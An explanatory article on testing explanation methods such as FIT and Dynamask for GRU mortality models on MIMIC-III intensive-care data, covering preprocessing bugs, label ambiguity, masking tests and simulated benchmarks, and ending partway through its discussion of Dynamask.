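# Testing explanations of clinical time-series models on MIMIC-III intensive-care mortality prediction

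## The database, the mortality task and the lack of true importances

MIMIC-III is a large, openly available database of intensive-care patient records. One standard machine-learning task on it is to predict whether a patient will die, using the first 48 hours of their vital signs and laboratory results. Neural networks do this moderately well, but they output only a probability of death, with no explanation. Several research groups have therefore built methods that score each input by how much it contributed to a prediction, and since 2020 they have tested many of these methods on this task.

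Explanations of these models are hard to test because nobody knows the correct importance scores. The hospital recorded which patients died, but its records can't show which readings a network trained years later relies on. Researchers therefore overwrite the inputs that an explanation method ranks highest and measure how the prediction changes. What this test can establish depends a good deal on how the patient data were collected and prepared, including some unintended effects of the preprocessing code.

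### MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV

MIMIC stands for Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. The records come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, and cover the years 2001 to 2012. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 patients aged 16 or over, with 49,785 hospital admissions and 53,423 stays in intensive care, and 7,870 newborns. (They describe the 53,423 as hospital admissions, but their breakdown by care unit shows that these are intensive-care stays, and one admission can include several.) The adults' median age was 65.8 years, and their median stay in intensive care was 2.1 days. Of the adult admissions, 11.5% ended in death in the hospital, and 8.5% of the intensive-care stays ended in death in the unit. The death rate in the unit ranged from 3.6% in the cardiac surgery recovery unit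 to 10.5% in the medical unit.

*MIMIC-III Clinical Database*, the official release page (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2016), lists over forty thousand patients, which is consistent with the detailed counts. The database contains bedside vital signs recorded about once an hour, along with laboratory results, medications, procedures, nurses' and doctors' notes, and dates of death.

Access is free, but researchers must first complete a recognised course on protecting human research participants and sign a data use agreement. Approval takes at least a week. Under the agreement, users promise PhysioNet, the platform that distributes the database, not to try to identify anyone or share their access. Under PhysioNet's licence, they also agree to contribute the code behind their publications to a repository open to other researchers.

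MIMIC-III has a successor, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), which describes 94,458 intensive-care stays by 65,366 people at the same hospital between 2008 and 2022. Someone who only wanted a good mortality model would have reason to prefer the newer and larger dataset. The explanation studies kept to MIMIC-III, presumably because a new method's results there can be compared with earlier ones.

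### How one task became the usual test

Researchers were already explaining mortality models on MIMIC-III before 2020. *ISeeU* (2019), for example, paired a mortality network with Shapley values, a game-theory technique that divides a result among its contributors. The task in its present form comes from *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues, 2020), which introduced an explanation method called FIT and tested it on simulated data and on MIMIC-III.

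They also released *time series explainability*, a code repository with scripts that query a local copy of MIMIC-III and build the mortality data from it. This probably did as much as the method itself to establish the pattern. Turning 26 linked database tables into a clean set of patient histories takes many small decisions, and the scripts let later groups reuse these decisions. *MIMIC-Extract* (2019), which offered a general pipeline for this task, pointed out that most papers did not share their extraction code and that this could create differences in results that were hard to explain. Leung, Rooke and colleagues, who developed WinIT, took their MIMIC-III code from the repository of Dynamask, a method that came between FIT and WinIT, and their simulated data from FIT's repository.

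The data also attract people who build explanations because the predictions concern patients' survival, which helps to justify the work, and because doctors recognise the input variables. If a method singles out creatinine in hour 40, a doctor can at least have an opinion about it, which would hardly be possible for one sample of a vibration signal.

### From hospital records to a table of numbers

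Tonekaboni and colleagues take the first 48 hours of adult intensive-care admissions and average each feature's readings, such as heart rate or sodium, within each hour. Each patient's data then form a table with the 48 hours along one side and the features along the other. Each cell is an *observation*, the value of one feature in one hour for one patient.

The features are eight vital signs and, according to the paper, twenty laboratory results. The exact lists are in tint, a public Python library of explanation tools whose data loader follows the FIT repository. The vital signs are heart rate, respiratory rate, oxygen saturation, temperature, glucose, and systolic, diastolic and mean blood pressure. The laboratory list includes albumin, bilirubin and white blood cells. It also includes glucose again, because both bedside nurses and laboratories test it.

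Many cells are empty because nobody draws blood every hour. Filling them in before the model sees the data is called *imputation*. Tonekaboni and colleagues fill in missing vital signs with the patient's own average over the 48 hours, and missing laboratory results with the most recent earlier value. They exclude any patient with a feature that was never measured. This leaves 22,988 admissions, and they use 65% to train the model, 15% to tune it and 20% to test it.

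The code in tint keeps about 43% of the adult intensive-care stays in the database. Most of the loss comes from stays shorter than 48 hours, which the code drops. The median stay is 2.1 days, so this removes nearly half of them. The code also keeps only patients with a recorded age below 300. This excludes everyone over 89, because the database shifts their birth dates to protect privacy, making them appear to be more than 300 years old.

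The code in tint only partly excludes patients with missing features. It checks only vital signs, and only those with at least one entry in the patient's chart. A vital sign that nobody charted therefore keeps its initial value of zero, as does a laboratory test that nobody ordered. Requiring every feature would have excluded many patients, since comments in the code list 146,697 rows for albumin in the laboratory table, against 797,476 for creatinine. But no living patient has a sodium level of zero, so a zero gives the network an easy sign that the test was never done, which has clinical consequences of its own.

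Two further details affect *masking*, which means replacing chosen observations with other values so that the model no longer receives the originals. When the first blood sample comes in hour 6, tint copies its result backwards into hours 1 to 5 as well as forwards. A single blood test can therefore fill a dozen or more cells with the same number, and masking one cell leaves the rest in place. The loader also appends four fixed patient characteristics and repeats each one 48 times, so age counts as 48 separate observations.

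### Four feature counts and an unclear label

Published descriptions of this task report 27, 28, 31 or 32 features. The text of the FIT paper lists 28 (eight vital signs and twenty laboratory results), but a table in the same paper gives 27. The code in tint suggests why. Its list of laboratory tests is missing a comma between "HEMOGLOBIN" and "LACTATE", so Python joins the two strings into one. The program then looks for a test called HEMOGLOBINLACTATE, finds none in the records, and leaves that column at zero for every patient. This lowers the feature count by one but removes both the hemoglobin and lactate measurements.

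Jang, Kim and Yang (2025) report 32 features in *TIMING* and explain that they restored a laboratory variable that had been accidentally omitted. Addition then accounts for all four numbers, although the papers do not explain them this way.

| Features reported | Likely make-up | Observations per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 8 vital signs and 19 laboratory entries, one of them the empty merged entry | 1,296 |
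| 28 | 8 vital signs and 20 laboratory results | 1,344 |
| 31 | the 27 entries plus sex, age, ethnicity and whether this is the admission's first intensive-care stay | 1,488 |
| 32 | the 28 features plus the same four characteristics | 1,536 |

The loss of lactate matters because it builds up in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen, and doctors in intensive care watch it closely. When Jang and colleagues inspected patients whose deaths the model had correctly predicted, their method marked lactate more strongly than any other feature. Any study that ran the unrepaired code was explaining a network that had never received a lactate value, so any method that found lactate important to that network would have been wrong.

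Papers also word the outcome differently. Tonekaboni and colleagues call it "48 hour mortality", some later papers write of death within 48 hours, and Jang and colleagues describe in-hospital mortality. In tint, the label is 1 when the time of death falls between the patient's arrival in the intensive-care unit and departure from it. The dataset already excludes stays under 48 hours, so the label cannot sensibly mean death within the first 48 hours. A patient who died in the unit at hour 30, for example, would have been excluded. The network receives data from those 48 hours and predicts whether the patient dies later in the same intensive-care stay.

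This label also differs from in-hospital mortality, because a patient who leaves the unit alive and dies on an ordinary ward a week later counts as a survivor. Among all adults in MIMIC-III, Johnson and colleagues count 5,748 deaths in hospital and 4,565 in intensive care, so the two labels differ for about a fifth of the patients who died in hospital. Jang and colleagues may have changed the label when they repaired the features, but they mention only two changes to the FIT pipeline, the restored variable and a constant fill for missing entries, so "in-hospital" may just be loose wording.

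The task can still test explanations despite these differences, because a method can explain a network that predicts death in the unit just as well as one that predicts death in the hospital. But two papers that report results for "MIMIC-III mortality" may use networks trained on somewhat different inputs, so a small gap between their results deserves little weight.

### The standard model

The network that most of these studies explain is small. It is a *gated recurrent unit*, or GRU, usually with a single layer. A GRU reads the table one hour at a time and keeps a running summary, a list of numbers $h_t$, that it updates after each hour $t$:

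$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

Here $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate summary computed from the new hour's values and the old summary, $z_t$ contains gates between 0 and 1 that the network also computes, and $\odot$ means multiplication entry by entry. A gate near 0 keeps the old content, and a gate near 1 replaces it with the candidate's. Usually, a final step turns the summary after hour 48 into a probability of death. An early observation can influence the result only through what later summaries retain of it, and the gates that control this depend on the other observations. This is the main reason one cannot read the importance of each input off a GRU's weights the way one might with a simple risk score.

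Tonekaboni and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.7939 for their model, meaning that it gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor about four times in five. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect ranking would score 1.

### Scores for every observation

An *attribution* is a score for how much an observation contributed to a model's prediction. The model $F$ turns a patient's table $x$, which has $T$ hours and $D$ features, into a probability. An attribution method returns a second table of the same size, with one score $A_{t,d}$ for each observation $x_{t,d}$. A *signed attribution* also shows whether the observation raised or lowered the prediction. Many of the methods designed for time series give only the size of the contribution.

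Gradient methods ask how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. The best known, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a reference table $x'$, often all zeros, to the real one, and adds up the sensitivity along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_{t,d}(x) = (x_{t,d}-x'_{t,d})\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_{t,d}}\,d\alpha$$

Each observation receives a signed attribution score, and the scores sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the patient and for the reference.

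Occlusion methods replace an observation, run the model again and use the change in output as the observation's importance score. Plain feature occlusion replaces the observation with zeros or random noise, while an augmented version uses values from other patients in the training data. FIT and WinIT are related methods that train a second model to generate plausible replacements.

A learned mask scores all the observations together. It gives each observation a weight between 0 and 1, which sets how much of the original value is kept and how much is replaced by a substitute. Optimisation adjusts the weights until a few observations with high weights account for most of the prediction. Dynamask works this way, and a later method, Extrmask, also learns the substitute values.

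Attention methods require a network that computes weights for combining hours or features, and they use those weights as importance scores. RETAIN, which the FIT repository includes for comparison, is an example. These methods can't be applied to a plain GRU, which has no such weights.

### What the model uses, what predicts death and what causes it

If a method gives lactate in hour 40 the highest score for a patient, that should mean the trained network relied on that value in its prediction for that patient. The score is easy to misread as evidence that the lactate was killing the patient, or that high lactate goes with death in these records.

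A feature can predict death without causing it. For example, a failing circulation may raise lactate, lower blood pressure and kill the patient. A network may also not use a good predictor, because other features carry the same information. The intensive-care features include many such near-duplicates: mean blood pressure follows closely from systolic and diastolic pressure, and hematocrit and hemoglobin both track the amount of red blood cells. Two networks could reach the same AUROC while one relies on hematocrit and the other on hemoglobin, and studying the patients alone would not reveal which network used which. Lactate in the unrepaired data is the clearest example of an unused predictor, because the network cannot be using it even though it may predict death as well as ever.

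An attribution is *faithful* if it reflects what the model uses, and *plausible* if it agrees with what clinicians know or expect. Plausibility is much easier to achieve. Jang and colleagues reasonably describe the lactate scores as consistent with clinical knowledge. They also find it reassuring that lower blood pressure counts towards survival in patients the model correctly predicted would live, citing a well-known trial of intensive blood-pressure treatment. But that trial concerned the long-term control of high blood pressure, and in intensive care low pressure is often a sign of shock. If the scores had linked lower blood pressure to death, a supporting citation would have been at least as easy to find. Clinicians' agreement is valuable for other reasons, but it is weak evidence of how a network works internally.

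An invented patient, cut down to four hours and three features, shows how masking tries to get at faithfulness instead.

| Feature | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 88 | 92 | 104 | 116 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 124 | 118 | 104 | 94 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.2 |

The laboratory took no sample in hour 2, so the second 1.6 is an imputed value. Now let the "model" be a formula simple enough to check by hand:

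risk in percent = 10 + 10 × (lactate in hour 4 − 2) + 0.5 × (120 − systolic pressure in hour 4)

For this patient, the formula gives 10 + 22 + 13, a risk of 45%. One explanation ranks the last lactate value first. Replacing that value, 4.2, with the patient's average over the four hours, 2.6, lowers the risk to 29%. Another explanation ranks the last heart rate first. Replacing that value, 116, with the patient's average of 100 leaves the risk at 45%, because the formula doesn't use heart rate. Masking therefore shows that the second explanation is wrong about this model, even though a doctor might well find a racing heart the more alarming sign.

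The size of the fall depends on the *replacement value*, the number substituted for the masked one. With the previous hour's lactate, 3.0, the risk drops only to 33%. Researchers also mask with zero. They usually standardise each feature first, so zero stands for its average over the training data. If that average were 2.0, the risk would drop to 23%. The measured effect ranges from 12 to 22 percentage points for the same model and explanation.

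The test is unnecessary when the formula is known. Anyone with a GRU's file can also inspect every weight and compute the output for any table, but the file does not contain a list of importances, and it is not obvious that a single correct list exists. Suppose a different rule for the same patient raises an alarm if lactate exceeds 4 or systolic pressure is under 95. Both conditions hold in hour 4. Masking either value alone changes nothing, because the other still triggers the alarm, but masking both turns it off. One could reasonably call each observation important, or neither, or only the pair. Trained networks contain many such cases, and attribution methods differ in how they handle them.

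A masked table may also no longer resemble any patient. Such an *out-of-distribution input* is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the model's output may mean little. A large change in output after masking could then occur because the table is unusual, not because the model lost information it relied on.

### Simulated data with a known rule

MIMIC-III has no true importances to compare explanations with, so the same papers also use artificial data whose labels follow a rule the researchers wrote. Two such datasets, State and Switch-Feature, appear repeatedly, and both go back to the FIT study.

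Each sequence in State has three features, here called A, B and C, and a hidden switch with two positions. At each time step, the switch's position determines the mean of each feature and which feature affects the label. In one position, the probability that the label is 1 is the logistic function of B's current value, $1/(1+e^{-B})$, and in the other it is the same function of C's. Feature A never affects the label. Jang and colleagues generate 1,000 sequences of 200 steps, train on 800 and test on the other 200.

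In Switch-Feature, a hidden switch with three positions, one for each feature, determines which feature is relevant. Each sequence has 100 steps. At each step the switch stays in place with probability 0.95, so the same feature tends to stay relevant for a while before changing. The features also vary smoothly over time, which makes the series look slightly more like a real recording.

Because the rule is known, researchers can mark the observations that determined each label, then count how many of them an attribution method finds and how many others it selects by mistake. But researchers differ in which observations they mark. Jang and colleagues follow the Dynamask study and mark the relevant feature at every time step. Tonekaboni and colleagues mark State observations only where the hidden switch changes, because FIT is designed to find the moments when a prediction shifts. Under the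 switching probabilities that Jang and colleagues report, a change should occur at about 36 of the 200 steps. A method that found exactly those moments would score very well under Tonekaboni and colleagues' 2020 marking but miss more than four fifths of the observations that Jang and colleagues mark.

A deeper difficulty is that the marks describe how the labels arose, while the attribution is supposed to describe a model. Jang and colleagues themselves note that a trained network is not guaranteed to attend to the observations that the rule uses. If it has learned a shortcut instead, a faithful explanation should show the shortcut and will score worse for doing so.

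Even a perfect model would not match the marks. It cannot see the hidden switch and has to infer the position from the features. In State, B averages 1.6 in one position and −0.4 in the other, so B is a good clue to where the switch is, including at the steps where only C affects the label. The best possible prediction from the features at a given step is a weighted mixture,

$$P(\text{label}=1) = P(\text{B matters})\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-B}} + P(\text{C matters})\cdot\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

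and both of the weights depend on A, B and C together. In Switch-Feature, the values from several steps back help as well, since the switch seldom moves. An attribution that gave B some credit at a step marked only for C would therefore be correct about the ideal model, and the answer key would count it as an error.

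## The 2020 FIT study: removing observations and measuring lost accuracy

FIT (Feature Importance in Time) explains changes in a prediction. The network updates its estimate of a patient's risk of death as each hour of data arrives, and FIT scores each new reading by how much of the change it accounts for. *What went wrong and when?*, the 2020 paper that introduced FIT, also set the pattern for the masking tests by measuring how much worse the network became at distinguishing patients who died from survivors after observations were removed.

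### The FIT score

The score is a difference between two Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences. A KL divergence measures how far a distribution $Q$ is from a distribution $P$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_c P(c)\,\ln\frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

Here $c$ runs over the two outcomes, death and survival, and the divergence is zero when $P$ and $Q$ agree. If $X_{1:t}$ stands for all readings up to hour $t$, and $x_{S,t}$ for the readings of a chosen feature or set of features $S$ in that hour, the FIT score is

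$$I(x_{S,t})=\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{1:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{1:t-1})\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y\mid X_{1:t})\,\|\,p(y\mid X_{1:t-1},x_{S,t})\big)$$

The first term is the total shift in the prediction when the new hour arrives. The second is the part that stays unexplained when the network receives only the chosen reading from that hour. A reading that accounts for the whole shift gets a score equal to the first term, and one that accounts for none of it scores about zero. The score is negative if the reading alone would have moved the prediction further from where it ended up. A reading can score positive whether it raised or lowered the predicted risk.

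A network can't process an hour in which most readings are missing, so FIT needs values for the features outside $S$. It draws them from a generator, a second recurrent network that reads the earlier hours and outputs a multivariate normal distribution for the current one. The distribution includes the covariances between features, so the chosen reading also informs the values drawn for the others. With one seen feature $s$ and one unseen feature $u$, the generator's best guess for the unseen value is

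$$\mu_u+\frac{\sigma_{us}}{\sigma_s^2}(x_s-\mu_s)$$

where $\mu$ is the value that the generator expects from the earlier hours, $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance of the seen feature and $\sigma_{us}$ is the covariance of the two. FIT draws several sets of values, runs the network on each and averages the predictions.

To see how the covariances affect the scores, suppose a network receives lactate and heart rate but uses only lactate, and a new hour of data raises its predicted risk for a patient from 20% to 60%. The total shift is $0.6\ln 3+0.4\ln 0.5$, or about 0.38.

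| Reading seen from the new hour | Average predicted risk | Unexplained shift | FIT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lactate | 60% | 0 | 0.38 |
| Heart rate, if unrelated to lactate | 20% | 0.38 | 0 |
| Heart rate, if it tends to rise with lactate | 40% | 0.08 | 0.30 |

In the last row, the high heart rate leads the generator to draw high lactate values, which raise the predicted risk. FIT therefore attributes most of the shift in risk to heart rate, even though heart rate did not contribute to it. The FIT score measures how well a reading predicts the network's output. This is close to measuring what the network uses only when the features are fairly independent, given the patient's history.

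The score also credits a reading only if the prediction changes in the same hour. In the public reviews from NeurIPS, the conference that published *What went wrong and when?*, one referee described a simple failure. Suppose a network changes its prediction only if a feature equals 1 in two consecutive hours. Both values are necessary, but the prediction doesn't change until the second hour, so the first value gets no credit. The referee thought this was a serious gap for medicine, where a drug may have little immediate effect and a large one later.

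*Temporal Dependencies in Feature Importance for Time Series Prediction* (Leung, Rooke and colleagues, 2021) tested a similar case on simulated series in which a spike in one feature changes the label, either immediately or two steps later. It scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 when the true cause always ranks first. FIT scored 0.803 with the immediate change and 0.002 with the delayed one. The likely reason, given FIT's formula, is that the prediction doesn't change when the spike occurs, so there is no shift to explain. When the prediction does change two steps later, it changes regardless of the current readings, so all of them seem to explain the shift. DeepLIFT, an older method that passes differences from a reference input back through the network, scored 0.887 with the immediate change and 0.883 with the delayed one.

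### The two masking tests on MIMIC-III

Tonekaboni and colleagues measured the *AUROC drop*, the fall in AUROC after masking the observations that a method ranks highest. In one version of the test, they masked every observation whose score was above the 95th percentile. In the other, they masked each patient's top 50 observations, but only in patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85. Both versions replaced each masked value with the feature's previous reading. According to Leung and colleagues, that reading also overwrote all later values of that feature.

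A referee asked whether the 95th percentile applied to the whole test set or to each patient separately. Leung and colleagues took it to mean the whole test set, in which case roughly 300,000 of six million observations would be selected. That is about 65 per patient on average, but the number for each patient depends on the method, and FIT would presumably select most of its observations from patients whose predictions swing widely.

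Leung and colleagues later repeated both tests with their own network. They do not describe selecting patients for the top-50 test, so their results are a useful comparison. The errors they report are standard deviations over five training folds.

| Method | Top 5%, 2020 study | Top 50, selected patients, 2020 study | Top 5%, Leung and colleagues | Top 50, Leung and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
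| FIT | 0.046 | 0.133 | 0.066 ± 0.007 | 0.073 ± 0.007 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.045 | 0.067 | 0.025 ± 0.002 | 0.021 ± 0.003 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.028 | 0.095 | 0.047 ± 0.004 | 0.067 ± 0.008 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.036 | 0.056 | 0.021 ± 0.003 | 0.020 ± 0.004 |

FIT came first in both of the original tests, but its lead of 0.001 over DeepLIFT in the top-5% test is too small to be meaningful. A referee pointed out that the two results were statistically indistinguishable and asked for the table to mark them as joint winners. FIT's leads over Integrated Gradients (0.010) and feature occlusion (0.018) are larger than the variation between folds that Leung and colleagues found for any of these methods, though that variation is only a rough guide because it comes from different networks. In Leung and colleagues' own top-5% test, FIT was clearly ahead of all three methods.

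The top-50 test gave FIT a much larger lead, 0.038 over feature occlusion and 0.066 over DeepLIFT. But it only included patients whose predicted risk changed by more than 0.85, which means going from below 15% to above 85% or the reverse. Probably few patients did, and they are the ones FIT suits best, because its score divides up shifts in risk. The test excludes patients whose risk is 90% from the first few hours onwards. For them, the total shift in each later hour is close to zero and so are FIT's scores, even though the network may be relying heavily on those hours to keep the risk high.

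The choice of replacement value probably also helps FIT. Replacing a reading with the previous one partly undoes the new hour's update, and FIT measures shifts from the prediction made just before that hour. Integrated Gradients, with its usual reference of zeros, scores a reading by how far it is from the average patient's. A heart rate that has been high for two days can therefore score well under Integrated Gradients, but replacing it with the previous hour's equally high value changes very little.

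Without the selection, most of FIT's lead over occlusion disappears. In the top-50 test of Leung and colleagues, FIT is ahead by 0.006, less than the error on either result. The drops also differ less between the two tests. In the 2020 study, they were 1.5 to 3.4 times as large in the selected patients as in the top-5% test, while in the repeat the ratio was between 0.8 and 1.4. Selection can't explain every difference between the studies, since DeepLIFT also did much worse in the repeated top-5% test, where neither study selected patients. But it is the most likely reason the 0.133 drop is so large, so that figure is not a good estimate of the effect of masking 50 observations in an ordinary patient.

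### When two features carry the same information

FIT can score a set of features together, and a referee suggested grouping correlated features. Tonekaboni and colleagues did this for MIMIC-III by hierarchical clustering on rank correlations, which gave five groups. Masking whole groups lowered AUROC by only 0.004 to 0.011. The largest drop had an error of 0.015, so it may well have been zero.

Some of the groups may still have mattered to the network. The clustering put the bedside and laboratory glucose values in different groups, so masking either group left the network with a glucose value. The clustering may have separated them because imputation fills gaps differently in vital signs and laboratory results, which can make two measurements of the same substance look only loosely related from hour to hour.

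Such a duplicate can completely hide a feature's effect on AUROC. Suppose a network's risk score is the sum of the two glucose values, each measured in standard deviations from the average, and the two are always equal. A patient with values of 2 and 2 scores 4, and a patient with 1 and 1 scores 2. Replacing every patient's laboratory value with zero halves these scores to 2 and 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the patients' scores, which stays the same, so it does not drop. Masking both columns gives every patient the same score and lowers AUROC to 0.5. Masking one column at a time would therefore make glucose look unimportant, even though the network uses nothing else.

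A network that used the higher of the two glucose values would behave like the alarm rule with two triggers. For a patient with above-average glucose, masking one value would not change the prediction. Feature occlusion has the same weakness when it computes its scores, because it also replaces one value and leaves the duplicate in place. For that patient, it would give each glucose reading half the credit in the first network and none in the second.

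FIT largely avoids this. Given one glucose reading, a good generator can fill in the other, so each reading accounts for nearly the whole shift and both get high scores. This may partly explain why FIT did better than occlusion. But as in the heart-rate example, FIT would also give a high score to a duplicate that the network ignored completely. Masking that duplicate would use up one of the 50 places without changing the network's prediction.

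### Checking explanations against a network with random weights

An explanation method could do fairly well in a masking test even if its scores depended little on the network. It might just give high scores to abnormal readings, which a mortality model is quite likely to use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) introduced a check for this problem, in which researchers replace the network's learned weights with random ones, compute the explanation again and compare it with the original. For a model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, a gradient explanation consists of the two weights, so it changes when they do. A method that scored readings only by how abnormal they were would return the same scores as before. Researchers can randomise all the weights at once, work backwards from the output layer, or change one layer at a time.

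Tonekaboni and colleagues applied the check to FIT, but FIT was very unlikely to fail it. FIT computes its scores directly from the network's predictions, so the scores change whenever the predictions do. Passing shows that the scores depend on the network, but it is little evidence that they are right.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that, for image classifiers, the check is also a poor way to rank methods. Explanations made of random noise get nearly perfect results, because one sample of noise never resembles the next. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the plain gradient, did worse than Integrated Gradients on the randomisation check but substantially better on a faithfulness test that occludes parts of the image. Part of the reason is that randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the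 lower layers don't respond to some part of the input, a faithful explanation should give that part a low score both before and after randomisation.

The result can also depend on the task and on small choices in the comparison. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), Guided Backpropagation passed once the researchers designed a task in which they could control which object determined the label. Binder and colleagues also cite a finding that Integrated Gradients passes only if one keeps the signs of its scores. *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) proposes two repairs. One averages over repeated samples to reduce noise, and the other avoids comparing the explanations by similarity. The basic requirement still holds despite these criticisms, since a method that gave the same explanation for a trained and a random GRU would be useless for the mortality task.

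### The trouble with using outcomes

AUROC compares predictions with patients' outcomes, but a faithful explanation only has to reflect what the network did. Jang and colleagues therefore object to evaluating explanations by drops in performance. They argue that if a network has learned to rely on a misleading feature, masking that feature can improve its performance, so the explanation that correctly identified it scores badly.

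An example with four invented patients shows this. The network adds points for lactate, and it has also learned to add 20 points when doctors never ordered a certain test. That pattern held in the training data but doesn't hold for these patients.

| Patient | Outcome | Points from lactate | Points from the missing test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Died | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | Died | 20 | 0 | 20 |
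| 3 | Survived | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 4 | Survived | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Each patient who died can be paired with each survivor, which gives four pairs. The network ranks both patients who died above patient 4 and below patient 3, so its AUROC is 0.5. A faithful explanation for patient 3 ranks the missing test first. Masking that signal lowers patient 3 to 15 points, which puts all four pairs in the right order and raises AUROC to 1. The AUROC drop is therefore −0.5. Masking something the network never uses would give a drop of zero, so an explanation that ranked it first would appear better.

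The problem can arise even without a misleading feature. Whenever a network gives a survivor a high risk, a faithful explanation identifies the readings that raised it, and masking them tends to correct the mistake. The networks in these studies have AUROCs of about 0.8, so if we pair a patient who died with one who survived, they rank the survivor as higher risk in roughly one in five pairs. In those pairs, faithful explanations tend to lower the score of the method that produced them.

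The AUROC drop arguably shows which observations the network's accuracy depends on, which might matter to a hospital deciding which measurements to keep collecting. But FIT isn't meant to explain accuracy. FIT's score is calculated without outcomes and describes a shift in the prediction whether or not the shift was in the right direction.

Leung and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this objection matters in practice. Besides the AUROC drop, they measured the average absolute change in the predictions, which can be calculated without knowing patients' outcomes. In the top-5% test, this was 0.056 for FIT, 0.045 for feature occlusion, 0.031 for DeepLIFT and 0.030 for Integrated Gradients. The two measures ranked these four methods in the same order, and all eight methods compared in the same order apart from one tie. This is probably because most of what a reasonably accurate network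 relies on helps to predict death, so the cases in which masking causes a mistake outweigh those in which it corrects one. The two measures could easily disagree for a less accurate network, or for one trained at a hospital with different habits of ordering tests.

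## The 2021 Dynamask study: measuring how far the prediction moves

*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced an explanation method called Dynamask and applied a test to the mortality task that only measures how far predictions move. The test uses no outcome labels, so finding a misleading feature can't lower an explanation's score. Dynamask searches the whole record for a small set of observations that together account for the final prediction, whereas FIT scores readings by how much the prediction shifts in a single hour.

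### Fitting a mask to one patient

For each patient, Dynamask fits a mask with one entry $m_{t,d}$ for each observation, running from 0 (fully replaced) to 1 (unchanged). The fitted entries serve as the attributions. The network receives the mixture

$$\tilde x_{t,d}=m_{t,d}\,x_{t,d}+(1-m_{t,d})\,\mu_{t,d}$$

Here $\mu_{t,d}$ is the feature's average over a window of hours before and after hour $t$. Another version averages only over the current and earlier hours, which suits a network that updates its prediction every hour without access to later values. A third version blurs the series with a bell-shaped weighting that spreads over more hours as the mask entry falls.

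Averaging over a narrow window changes a value little when it has been high for some time. For the invented patient, whose risk by the simple formula was 45%, replacing the last lactate value with the four-hour average of 2.6 lowers the risk to 29%, and a mask entry of 0.5 lowers it to 37%. If the window reaches only one hour to either side, the average for hour 4 is 3.6, and even an entry of 0 lowers the risk only to 39%. *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications* (2025) makes a similar objection, that local perturbations limit how well Dynamask can handle the long-range dependencies common in clinical data.

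Dynamask finds the mask by gradient descent. It repeatedly runs the perturbed table through the network and adjusts the mask to reduce a loss, while the network's own weights stay fixed. The loss has three terms:

$$L=L_e+\lambda_a L_a+\lambda_c L_c$$

The error term $L_e$ keeps the new prediction close to the old one. For a classifier it is the cross-entropy between them,

$$L_e=-\sum_c F_c(x)\,\ln F_c(\tilde x)$$

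where $F_c$ is the probability that the network gives to outcome $c$. Without another term, the mask could simply keep everything.

The size term $L_a$ prevents this. Dynamask sorts all the mask entries from smallest to largest and compares them with a target list, in which a chosen fraction $a$ of the entries are ones and the rest are zeros:

$$L_a=\sum_k\big(m_{(k)}-r_k\big)^2$$

In this formula, $m_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest mask entry and $r_k$ is the matching target. With twelve observations and $a=0.25$, the targets are nine zeros followed by three ones. The term controls how many observations the mask keeps without specifying which ones, and it pushes every entry towards 0 or 1. Its weight $\lambda_a$ grows during the fitting, so the entries can vary more freely at first and are held closer to 0 or 1 later.

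The last term adds up the jumps between neighbouring hours:

$$L_c=\sum_{t,d}|m_{t+1,d}-m_{t,d}|$$

Marking a single reading in the middle of a record creates two jumps, one up and one down. Marking a six-hour run there also creates two, but marking a run that reaches the last hour creates only one. The term therefore favours continuous runs, and slightly prefers those at either end of the record. *Failure Modes* plotted scores for two patients and found that Dynamask's varied less from hour to hour than other methods' and rose as organ failure approached. Some of that smoothness may come from the loss, so it is weak evidence about how the networks used the data.

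To choose $a$, Crabbé and van der Schaar propose fitting masks of several sizes and taking the smallest one whose error is below a set tolerance. For the invented patient, the formula uses only the last lactate value and the last systolic pressure, so keeping those two and averaging everything else preserves the 45% risk exactly. Keeping only the lactate value gives 37%, and keeping only the pressure gives 29%, so the best one-observation mask keeps lactate. Dynamask therefore reports only lactate if the tolerance allows an error of eight percentage points, and both observations otherwise.

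### Preserving a prediction or changing it

Dynamask can also run in reverse and look for the smallest set of observations whose removal changes the prediction most. The documentation of tint, which includes its own version of Dynamask, calls this mode a "deletion game" and the other a "preservation game".

The preserving and deletion masks can differ for the same network. The earlier alarm goes off if lactate is high or systolic pressure is low. When a patient meets both conditions, keeping either reading preserves the alarm, so the smallest preserving mask contains just one, chosen arbitrarily. Turning the alarm off requires removing both readings, so the deletion mask contains two. If the rule required both conditions, the preserving mask would contain two readings and the deletion mask one. Deletion has an advantage over plain occlusion here because it can find two readings that matter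 only when removed together.

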